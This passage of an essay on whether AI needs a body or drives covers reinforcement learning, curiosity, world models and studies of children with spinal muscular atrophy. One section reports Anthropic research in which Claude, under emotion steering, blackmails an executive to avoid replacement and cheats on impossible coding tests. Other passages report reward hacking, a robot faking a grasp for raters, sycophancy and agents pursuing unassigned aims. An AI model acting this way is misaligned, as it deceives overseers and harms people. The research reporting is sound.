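There is also some evidence that training matters more than having a body. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model gave its answers on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely after pretraining, but less closely after further training to prepare the model for users. GPT-4 had no body at either stage, so the change must have come from the training.

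Developers can also penalise mistakes through the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is more than 0.75. A model that learned to maximise this score would say "I don't know" whenever *p* was below 0.75. Kadambi and colleagues could reply that a persistent internal state would carry such caution over to tasks that no one had thought to score. They would need to test this, and having a body doesn't guarantee caution, since people are often overconfident too.

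### Emotion representations in Claude

Iacoboni also says that current systems have no persistent internal state that regulates their behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) complicates this claim. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave a list of numbers for each emotion, called an emotion vector. They then checked how strongly these vectors were active in other text.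 For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the activity changed with the dose, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

To find out whether the vectors affect decisions, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers while it worked by adding or subtracting a small multiple of a vector, which they call steering. In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from company emails that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one was too likely to recognise the test and never resorted to blackmail.

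Another test asked for a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. All the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat with a shortcut that gives wrong totals for other lists. Steering at the same modest strength had large effects in both tests:

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
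| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model's rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70 per cent with it strongly increased. With the vector increased, the model's written reasoning on the sums looked no more emotional than usual, so the vector changed more than the tone of the text.

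The effects depended on the particular emotion, not just on whether it was pleasant. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Steering strongly towards "angry" made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" led to more blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. A value function that produced one number for good or bad would not capture these differences. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

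A network without a body, hormones or a brainstem can have internal states that affect its choices much as emotions affect people's. The network seems to have acquired these states mainly in pretraining, because representing how the people in a text feel makes it easier to predict what they will do next.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these states may work very differently from human emotions, and they do not claim that the model feels anything. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for hours, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model uses the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters. It can look back at emotions from earlier in a conversation through attention, but the researchers found no lasting mood. Kadambi and colleagues could therefore say that the model still lacks the persistent state they ask for. Stanford's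 Luo Lab, in *How emotions affect LLMs*, considers it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

The steering experiments also don't show whether the model needs these representations to decide well. Making someone desperate may lead them to cheat, but that doesn't show that they rely on emotion when they sort documents. To imitate Elliot's injury, researchers would have to remove all the emotion vectors at once, then give the model weeks of ordinary office work and see whether its decisions got worse while its test scores didn't fall.

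## How trained networks get goals without inborn drives

A language model's ability to pursue goals, like the emotion vectors in Claude, seems to begin with learning to predict text. The goals the model pursues depend on later training and on what users ask for.

### Learning about goals from text

Pretraining minimises the model's average error over its training text. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

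*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token given the earlier ones, and the sum runs over all *T* positions. The formula contains no reward for being useful, finishing a job or staying switched on.

The people who wrote a language model's training text had goals, and they often wrote about other people who did too. Suppose a story mentions that Anna's neighbour keeps a spare key for her. Later Anna locks herself out, "so she went to see her", and the next word is "neighbour". A model that only tracks which words commonly follow "see her" might give "neighbour" a probability of 0.02, for an error of 3.9 (using natural logarithms). A model that also represents what Anna wants might give it 0.6, for an error of 0.5. Training therefore favours parameters that represent people's aims and how they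 pursue them. A model can learn to break a job into steps, or to change its approach when the first attempt fails, from enough stories like this and from forum threads in which a programmer tries one fix after another.

A pretrained model can use these patterns for any aim. It will continue a fraudster's email as readily as a bank's warning about fraud. Ma and Narayanan argue that motivation requires ranking some states as better than others, and that a purely predictive model has no such ranking. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the model has to represent how *Anna* ranks being indoors and being locked out. But it lacks a ranking that stays the same from one text to the next.

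### Preferences and checkable answers

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip. Instead, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, about 900 times. Developers use the same idea to give language models more consistent aims. The model writes two answers to a request, A and B, and a person picks one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

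*P*(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. In 2022 OpenAI reported training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on people's example answers and preferences. People preferred its answers to those of the company's 175-billion-parameter model, which had not had this training. The smaller model almost certainly didn't contain more knowledge, so the training must mainly have changed how it used the knowledge it had.

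People's judgements are slow to collect, and a rater may miss a mistake in a long proof. In maths and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code. One common method has the model answer the same problem several times and then compares the scores. Suppose it answers four times and the checker scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score gives that answer's *advantage*, so the four advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The training program then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction

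Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *p*(answer *i*)

where *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*, and ∇ log *p*(answer *i*) is the direction that raises the probability of that answer fastest. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two right answers and pushes down the probability of every token in the two wrong ones. On a similar problem, the model will be slightly more likely to reason as it did when it was right.

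The group's average is used as an estimate of the expected reward, so developers don't have to train a separate value function. This makes an advantage a rough reward prediction error. If only one of the four answers had been right, the average would have been 0.25 and that answer's advantage 0.75, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Every step in an answer gets the same advantage whether or not it helped, so a pointless detour in a right answer also gets +0.5.

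To turn the model into an agent, a developer connects it to a program that gives it a task and a list of tools, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results so that it can choose its next step. The user supplies the goal, such as finding out why two sets of invoices don't match. Developers also train models in this setup and reward them for finishing tasks, which favours models that keep working after a command fails. By the time a customer uses it, the model already tends to complete whatever task a user sets.

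### Artificial curiosity

A learner can't learn from rewards that it never earns, and a beginner at a hard task may never earn any. This is part of the case for Byrnes's claim that a learner needs curiosity early on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an artificial version in 1991, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. The learner predicts what it will observe after each action, and its prediction error becomes a bonus:

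reward = *e* + ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

Here *e* is the ordinary reward from the task. As the learner explores a place, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, with no external reward, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents had no access to the score during training, they earned more points than an agent acting at random in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. In some games, they did worse than random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a half-broken wall is harder to predict than a whole one, so the agents learned to keep hitting bricks. They also learned to avoid losing,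 because losing brought back the intact wall they had seen many times, and so acquired something like self-preservation without a drive to survive. Curiosity worked partly because game designers tend to show players new things when they make progress.

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test, because even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues compared an agent that had no bonus with two curious ones. One got a bonus for errors in predicting what would happen next. The other used a network with fixed, random parameters that turned each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learned to predict those numbers, and its error, which is larger for unfamiliar screens, was the bonus. These are the average scores in four games:

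| Game | No bonus | Bonus for next-step errors | Random-network bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The agent with the random-network bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent that predicted the next step did badly because the game sometimes randomly repeated its previous action. When it was close to a doorway, it couldn't predict which room it would be in a moment later, so it went back and forth between two rooms and kept collecting its bonus.

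Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves, because it can never predict the next pattern. In the 54-environment study, the researchers added a television that the agent could control to a simulated maze, and learning slowed drastically. The random network largely avoids the problem because it always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so chance doesn't cause errors in the second network's predictions.

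Schmidhuber's solution was to reward *improvement* in prediction, since no learner gets better at predicting static, but measuring improvement takes a lot of computation. Another method counts only errors about things the agent can affect, which fails if the agent can change what the television shows with a remote control. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate errors due to chance from errors due to ignorance.

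Even the best bonus did little to help the agent plan long-term. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, but opening an earlier door brings an immediate reward, and the agent seldom saved the keys.

A pretrained language model begins with much of the knowledge that curiosity would have helped it find, because its training text includes what curious people discovered. This makes early successes much more likely. A group of four answers has a 0.4 per cent chance of including a success if the model solves the problem on one attempt in a thousand, but a 68 per cent chance if it succeeds on one attempt in four.

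Pretraining therefore probably makes a curiosity bonus unnecessary for tasks like the ones people have written about. It helps less with a problem nobody knows how to solve, since the update can only strengthen answers the model sometimes gives. And if the people who wrote the training text hadn't been curious, the model would have had much less to learn from.

### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

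The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants to build motivation into the machine itself. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that tries to minimise a cost, which he describes as discomfort. The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

*IC* is the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort by fixed rules that training can't change. *TC* comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The critic is therefore a value function with the sign reversed. One part of the system proposes a sequence of actions, and another part, the world model, predicts their results. The system adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost, carries out the first action, and plans again.

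LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could be low when a legged robot is standing, when its energy supply is full, when it meets a new situation, or when it perceives joy in people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary by his employer at the time, adds costs for damage and for breaking hard-coded limits on behaviour. This design is very close to Byrnes's steering subsystem and has a similar difficulty. The designer has to fix the rule for "joy" before the world model has learned to represent joy. The designer could hard-wire a smile detector, but a photograph of smiling people might trigger it. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost.

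LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. It has raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Most of what he and his collaborators have built since 2022 concerns the world model and planning, not the drives. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, with each goal given as an image of the desired result.

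In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small world model without rewards, using only recordings of images and actions. The system turns the goal image and its predicted final state into lists of numbers, then searches for actions that minimize the distance between them. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained such a model so that this distance also approximates how hard it is to get from one state to the other. The distance is then a learned value function, as in the 2022 design, but it estimates how hard it is to reach a goal that someone else has chosen.

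The most recent system makes predictions at several timescales. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. The ant reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with one level of prediction and 73 per cent with three. Part of the improvement came from a better measure of progress. The lowest level represents the position of the ant's legs as well as its location, and the distance it measures to the goal hardly changes until the ant is close. Higher levels discard the leg positions and keep the location, so the distance they measure falls more steadily as the ant moves along the right corridor. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improvement carries over to a physical robot that replans as it moves.

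None of these four systems has a hard-wired drive, so a machine can evidently learn to plan without one. But they carry out short tasks that people choose for them, and LeCun designed the intrinsic cost for machines with much more autonomy.

### Networks with needs of their own

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to give a network something to lose. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and made the digits affect its learning rate. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the program simulated how the latest digit would affect the network's accuracy on recent images. If the simulation showed an improvement, the network "ingested" the digit and its learning rate changed. Otherwise, it rejected the digit.

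The researchers then swapped labels during training, so that "nine" might become the right answer for images of a zero. With a swap every hundred images, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate fell to nearly chance level, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When the labels never changed, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate.

The benefit that Man and colleagues attribute to vulnerability has a simpler explanation. When the rules keep changing, a network needs to learn faster, and only the homeostatic network had a useful way to adjust its learning rate. A program could do this by testing higher and lower rates on recent images, without making the network vulnerable to the digits. The researchers included a control whose rate drifted at random, but they didn't test such a program or compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate. Also,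 in their published pseudocode, the change in the rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the true one, so a misread digit doesn't have the unexpected effect that is supposed to make mistakes dangerous. The tests used only two simple sets of images.

Later work makes the needs more like an animal's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents earn rewards by keeping their internal states near set points. The study defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent in a bad state becomes less able to look after itself. Some agents can also sense a partner's internal state. Simulations cited by Kadambi and colleagues suggest that sensing another's need may not be enough to produce help. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents made of several smaller learners, each responsible for one need, that compete to choose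 the next action.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes treating an AI system's uncertainty as an internal state to regulate, which could change the system's goals or how fast it learns. Regulating uncertainty would be easier to try in office software than simulating a stomach, but the proposal is conceptual. Experiments so far show that software can be given needs and learn to meet them, but not that needs would make it better at accounting or programming.

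### Whether these systems have motivation

Gaurav Suri, a computational neuroscientist, argues in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* that current AI systems have no motivation. He writes that they can carry out tasks but don't "truly regulate their own action". He doesn't think motivation requires conscious feeling, and points to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. He thinks machines could be motivated in the same sense, by choosing the right kind of action and pursuing it with the right intensity.

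Trained agents already meet part of Suri's standard. A coding agent that gets an error can read the message, try a different repair and run the program again until it works. Most agents lack anything like the worm's hunger, which builds up between meals and changes how much the worm will tolerate. Some agents have also persistently pursued an aim nobody had assigned, according to an investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

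A sceptic could object that such agents only imitate the motivated people in their training text. The objection is serious if the question is whether the agents want things the way people do. It matters less to an employer, who needs the agent to keep working towards the goal when something goes wrong.

The designers of these systems supply the reward function that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply in animals, so in Byrnes's terms the designers act as the steering subsystem. Raters and answer-checking programs determine which outcomes count as good before the model has learned anything about them, as hunger and pain do for a child. The people who select the training text determine what the model learns from, as inborn biases direct a baby's attention to faces and speech.

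An animal's hypothalamus keeps producing rewards throughout its life, but developers usually score a model only during training. If the model's habits work badly in a new job, no reward corrects them until the developers train it again. The people who build and rate models also have bodies and drives. A rater who is tired and short of time will prefer a clear answer to a rambling one, and the model learns to give clear answers without ever being tired. Human drives may therefore have been necessary for producing these systems, but that doesn't mean the systems need drives of their own.

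### Rewards that are hard to specify

The biggest problem with relying on designers for goals is that they often can't write down what they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

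Human judges don't remove the problem, because they can reward only what they notice. In early work on learning from preferences, a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A penalty for lying applies only to detected lies, so it may teach a model to lie more carefully. Automatic checks can fail in the same way. Claude's shortcut on the evenly spaced lists would have passed all the tests, and training on those results would have made such shortcuts more common.

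Evolution also produced flawed rewards. For example, animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to remove the errors that stopped animals from reproducing. Developers may revise a reward function within months, and they use it to train systems that are increasingly good at finding its flaws.

This makes some kinds of paid work much harder to train for than others. A program can check a calculation in seconds, but a company may need years to find out whether it hired the right manager or funded the right research. Developers can use a quicker substitute, such as an experienced manager's opinion, but this trains the system to make decisions that look good to managers.

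## What people learn with little movement or without sight

Theories of embodied cognition hold that children build much of their thinking out of experiences such as crawling across a room and picking things up. A network without a body has no such experience, even if developers give it goals. People injured in adulthood can't properly test this idea because they have already had the experience, so the best evidence comes from people who grew up with little movement or without sight. If normal thinking can develop only through crawling, grasping or seeing, it shouldn't develop in someone who has never had that ability.

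These cases are a limited test because nobody grows up without a body. A child who can hardly move still feels touch and hunger and hears people talk.

### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. In type 1, weakness begins in the first six months of life, and without treatment children never sit unsupported. Most used to die before age two, but some now live much longer with help breathing and eating.

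*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. All of them used a ventilator, seven through an opening in the windpipe, and 20 had a feeding tube in the stomach. Most intelligence tests require a child to speak or handle objects, so the examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no in any clear way, such as raising an eyebrow or moving the eyes.

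In the intelligence test, Raven's matrices, the children chose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Their median IQ was 120 (range 100 to 130), compared with an average of 100 in the general population. Thirteen children also took a grammar test, in which they matched spoken sentences to pictures. Their median score was at the 50th percentile for their age. The children's movement scores were almost unrelated to their IQs (a correlation of 0.02) but strongly related to how clearly they spoke (0.83). The two oldest couldn't speak and scored only 3 and 4 out of 64 for movement, yet both had an IQ of 110.

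The study had no control group, and Raven's matrices measure only one kind of reasoning. The clinic saw 74 children with type 1 in this period, but the researchers excluded those with epilepsy, too little oxygen in the blood, or no reliable signal for yes and no. An examiner who knew the right answer might have unintentionally lingered over it. The children also weren't wholly passive, as 15 drove powered wheelchairs with a small joystick or a switch. I would not put much weight on the figure of 120, but only a large bias could have produced these scores in children with a serious intellectual disability.

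Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews nine studies that tested thinking in people with the disease. Three reported normal results, three reported results that were above average in some respects, and three reported impairment, which was more common in studies that included type 1. Two of the three that reported impairment are weak evidence. One relied on caregiver interviews, using a scale that counts expression and social interaction as part of cognition, and the other included only three children with the disease.

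The third study, which is harder to dismiss, compared 12 children with type 1 to 12 healthy children on matching games, which they played by looking at an item for two seconds. The groups did equally well at matching identical pictures, but the children with the disease were slower and less accurate at harder tasks, such as matching capital letters to small ones. The children with the disease may have been less used to the equipment, but that should have affected their picture matching too.

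### Spatial words without crawling

We would expect a lack of movement to matter most for learning about space. If an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then, in full view, hides it in another, young babies keep searching in the first place. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, cite a study of babies aged eight and a half months in which those who could crawl, or had moved around in a baby-walker, made this mistake less than those who had never moved around by themselves. Dutch children who walked early also used more spatial language at 32 months.

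Rivière's laboratory tested two-year-olds with the milder type 2 of the disease. These children can sit and reach, but they had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In one experiment, the researchers hid a toy under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray half a circle. Twelve children with the disease found the toy as often as healthy children of the same age. In another, a toy moved out of sight among three hiding places, and 14 children with the disease did better than the healthy ones. In a third, 12 French-speaking children with the disease understood spatial words as well as their peers and were better at producing them, especially the words for "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard.

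Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two explanations. A child who can't fetch a toy has to get someone else to do it, so they have more use for words that describe its location. These children may also watch more carefully. In the task with three hiding places, they took longer than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second. Weak muscles would have slowed them on both trials, so they were probably thinking before they reached on the first.

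These were small groups tested by one laboratory, and Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière warn that a brain which develops under unusual conditions may not show how development normally works. Crawling could be the usual way to learn about space even if it isn't the only way. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that children must move themselves around to learn where things are and how to talk about it.

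### Hand skills and the disease's effects on the brain

Drugs introduced since 2016 have made many children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy stronger. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Their median scores were 85 for cognition and 80 for language, on scales where the average is 100. Children with better hand skills scored higher on both, with correlations of 0.65 for cognition and 0.75 for language. Cognition had no clear relation to overall strength and movement, and adjusting for these barely changed the link between cognition and hand skills.

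Believers in embodied cognition would expect this pattern if babies learn about objects by handling them. Biagi and colleagues consider that explanation but also mention several others. Some items in the cognitive test require the child to reach for or handle something, although clumsiness doesn't affect the score. Hand control and thinking may use some of the same brain circuits, and a more severe case of the disease may harm both. The correlation with language was even higher than the one with cognition, which makes me suspect a cause broader than practice with objects.

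The disease could affect thinking directly, because the faulty gene is also active outside the spinal cord. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy with IQs of 40 or below. Brain scans showed slightly enlarged fluid spaces in both, and abnormal white matter in the boy. Neither child's IQ improved after treatment with one of the new drugs. The paper also cites a study in which 55 per cent of 20 treated children with type 1 had cognitive deficits.

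So if a child with this disease scores low, we can't tell whether the cause was too little movement or damage to the brain. A normal score is more informative, because brain damage would not raise it. If children can reason normally despite severe weakness and a disease that may harm the brain, extensive movement is probably not necessary for reasoning to develop.

### Recognising actions without being able to make them

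Motor simulation theories make a more specific claim about movement, that we use our own motor system to understand what other people are doing. On these theories, someone who sees a person throw a ball covertly imitates the throw in their motor system, and recognises the action because they know what they would be doing if they moved that way. The idea became popular after Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues discovered mirror neurons in macaques, which fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees one performed. Motor areas of the human brain also become active when people watch others act, but this activity might be a result of recognising the action rather than the means of recognising it.

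Studying people born without arms can test the theory for arm movements, because they have never made the movements they would need to imitate. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres, 2012) describes DC, a 51-year-old man with no left arm and a short right stump with only two fingers. He looked at drawings of hands turned at various angles and said whether each was a left or a right hand. Most people answer more slowly when the position would be awkward for their own hand, and psychologists had taken this as a sign that they imagine moving it. DC was as fast and accurate as seven men with arms, and awkward positions slowed him down too. He must have learned what hands can do by watching them. But some other people born without one or both hands have been much slower at this task.

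Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born with absent or severely shortened arms to 27 controls. They first showed clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and each later one was slightly longer, so the researchers could measure how much a person needed to see. They then showed point-light displays, the moving dots that had also caused trouble for Google's Gemini models. These are the median results, with the dot scores covering only the seven people who had legs:

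| Task | Born without arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clips needed to recognise a mimed arm action | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 | 18 | 17 |

The people without arms needed no more footage than the controls to recognise ordinary mimes. They had trouble only when arm actions were shown as dots. They recognised nearly all of those actions when an actor mimed them in normal video, so the actions were familiar to them. The eighth person, who had no legs either, did worse than the controls with both kinds of dot display.

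Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that vision is normally enough, and that motor simulation helps when the view is poor. Silently copying a movement may keep it in memory for longer while the observer works out what it is. After an earlier study of five of the same people, they thought vision was enough even for point-light displays, but they changed their minds after testing three more. The new conclusion also rests on a small group whose scores varied widely. Still, it gives Kadambi and colleagues some support for linking point-light displays to the body. But it supports only the claim that having arms is useful, since people without them still recognised half of the arm actions.

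The same debate extends to recognising facial expressions. Moebius syndrome paralyses most of the face from birth, so people with it can't copy a smile or a frown. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020), Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza gave 11 people with the syndrome five difficult tests. These included naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, judging a state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from forced ones. Two of them scored in the typical range on all five, meaning they did better on each test than roughly the lowest fifth of a group of highly educated young adults. Their own attempts at facial expressions were so slight that other people couldn't recognise them.

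The two successes are enough to refute the claim that nobody can read faces well without being able to imitate them. The other nine people fell short on at least one test, and a supporter of motor simulation could argue that they are the typical cases. But Moebius syndrome often affects sight as well, and seven of the nine did at least as badly at recognising who a face belonged to, or at hearing emotion in a voice. Facial paralysis can't easily explain those problems.

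### Colour without sight

Blind people can learn a cup's shape by touch, so their knowledge of cups is weak evidence that people can learn about things without sensing them. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) recommends colour as a stricter test, because only sight can detect it.

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues have compared the visual knowledge of sighted people with that of people blind from birth. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" are in meaning. Ostarek and Bottini point out that these verbs differ mostly in how intense or steady the light is, and sounds can differ in the same ways. This doesn't apply to colour words, but blind people still know that two lemons are likely to be the same colour and two cars may not be, so they understand how colour works in nature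 and in manufacturing. Some also judge the similarities between colours so accurately that their answers reproduce the colour wheel, with red closer to orange than to green.

Blind people are less reliable about particular facts. Bedny's group found that they often didn't know the usual colours of animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people both judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study it describes, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them.

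Part of the reason may be that sighted people seldom mention what everyone can see, so it is hard to work out an animal's usual colour from what they say about it. Ostarek and Bottini add that blind people may have little reason to care about animals' colours. Few people need to know what colour a hippopotamus is, whereas a banana's colour shows whether it is ripe.

Blind people might still understand colours by linking them to other sensations. John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Brain scans offer some evidence against this. When people thought about colours, similar colours produced similar patterns of activity. This happened in part of the visual cortex in sighted people, but in areas associated with language in blind people. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people can have a concept without re-creating the matching sensation, although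 they acknowledge that scans show only correlations. Blind people learn colour words while knowing the rest of the world through their other senses, so their success doesn't settle whether a language model could learn those words from text alone.

### What all these people still had

Spinal muscular atrophy leaves sensation intact, so even the weakest children in Milan could feel someone wash them or hold their hand. Their hormones still carried hunger signals to the hypothalamus, though most were fed through a tube. They also had the drives that Byrnes thinks a young learner may need. Clinicians have often remarked on how keenly children with the disease watch their surroundings, as we would expect of curious children who can't go and look.

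Other people made up for much of what the children couldn't do by fetching toys, answering questions and turning pages. All but one of the 22 children in Zappa's study went to school or kindergarten. Yang and colleagues suspect that too little conversation and schooling contributed to the severe disabilities of the two children they describe. Two cases can't establish that, especially since both children had abnormal brain scans, but social contact may well matter more than movement.

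Children can learn to think despite any one of these losses, but they might not be able to if they had all of them together. Helen Keller became deaf and blind at 19 months and later wrote books, but she learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. If she had also lacked touch, there would have been no way to teach her. None of these cases is evidence against Chalmers's view that a person born without any senses would probably never think.

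## Whether meaning can be learned from text without a body

People born blind learn colour words with the help of touch, hearing and everything else they know about the world. A network trained only on text has no senses. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think such a network can learn how people use words, but not what the words mean. On their view, a model could write a convincing report about a warehouse fire even though none of its words would refer to the fire.

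### Harnad's argument

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this view its best-known argument. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, built on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Harnad's argument has four premises:

1. A computer program handles symbols according to their shapes. Its rules for the symbol "horse" would work just as well if the symbol were "X17".
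2. The shapes are arbitrary, so a symbol's shape does not determine what it stands for.
3. A definition connects a symbol only to more symbols. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner goes from one string of unfamiliar characters to the next and never reaches a meaning.
4. If a system's symbols have no other connections, any meaning they have comes from the people who read them. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) puts it in restating the argument, the symbols in a book mean nothing to the book.

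Symbols can therefore mean something to the system itself only if some of them connect to something other than symbols. Harnad calls this connection grounding.

Harnad proposed to ground the meaning of words in two kinds of representation. *Iconic* representations are copies of what the senses receive, such as the image a horse casts on the retina. *Categorical* representations come from detectors, some inborn and some learned, that pick out what all horse images have in common. The word "horse" then gets its meaning from the detector. Not every word needs its own detector. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the phrase "striped horse".

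This solution requires sensors and a way of learning categories, which is much less than a human body, and nothing in the four premises involves muscles or hunger. Harnad thought that neural networks could learn the categories. A model trained on captioned photographs has roughly the arrangement he described, at least for things that cameras can capture.

### Traces of the world in text

Researchers still apply the argument to text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is ungrounded because many words get their meaning from our experience of the world.

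One reply is that text differs from the Chinese dictionary because the people who wrote it had bodies and senses, and the world affected what they wrote. Travel writers say that Lyon is about two hours from Paris by train because of where the two cities are. A model predicting thousands of such sentences will do better if its internal numbers place the cities correctly relative to each other. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent where places are and when things happened.

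A representation can match the structure of something without referring to it. An unlabeled map of French cities might also happen to fit some towns on another planet. It is a map of France because of how someone made it. So a critic can accept that a model has learned how cities are arranged and still deny that its word "Paris" refers to Paris.

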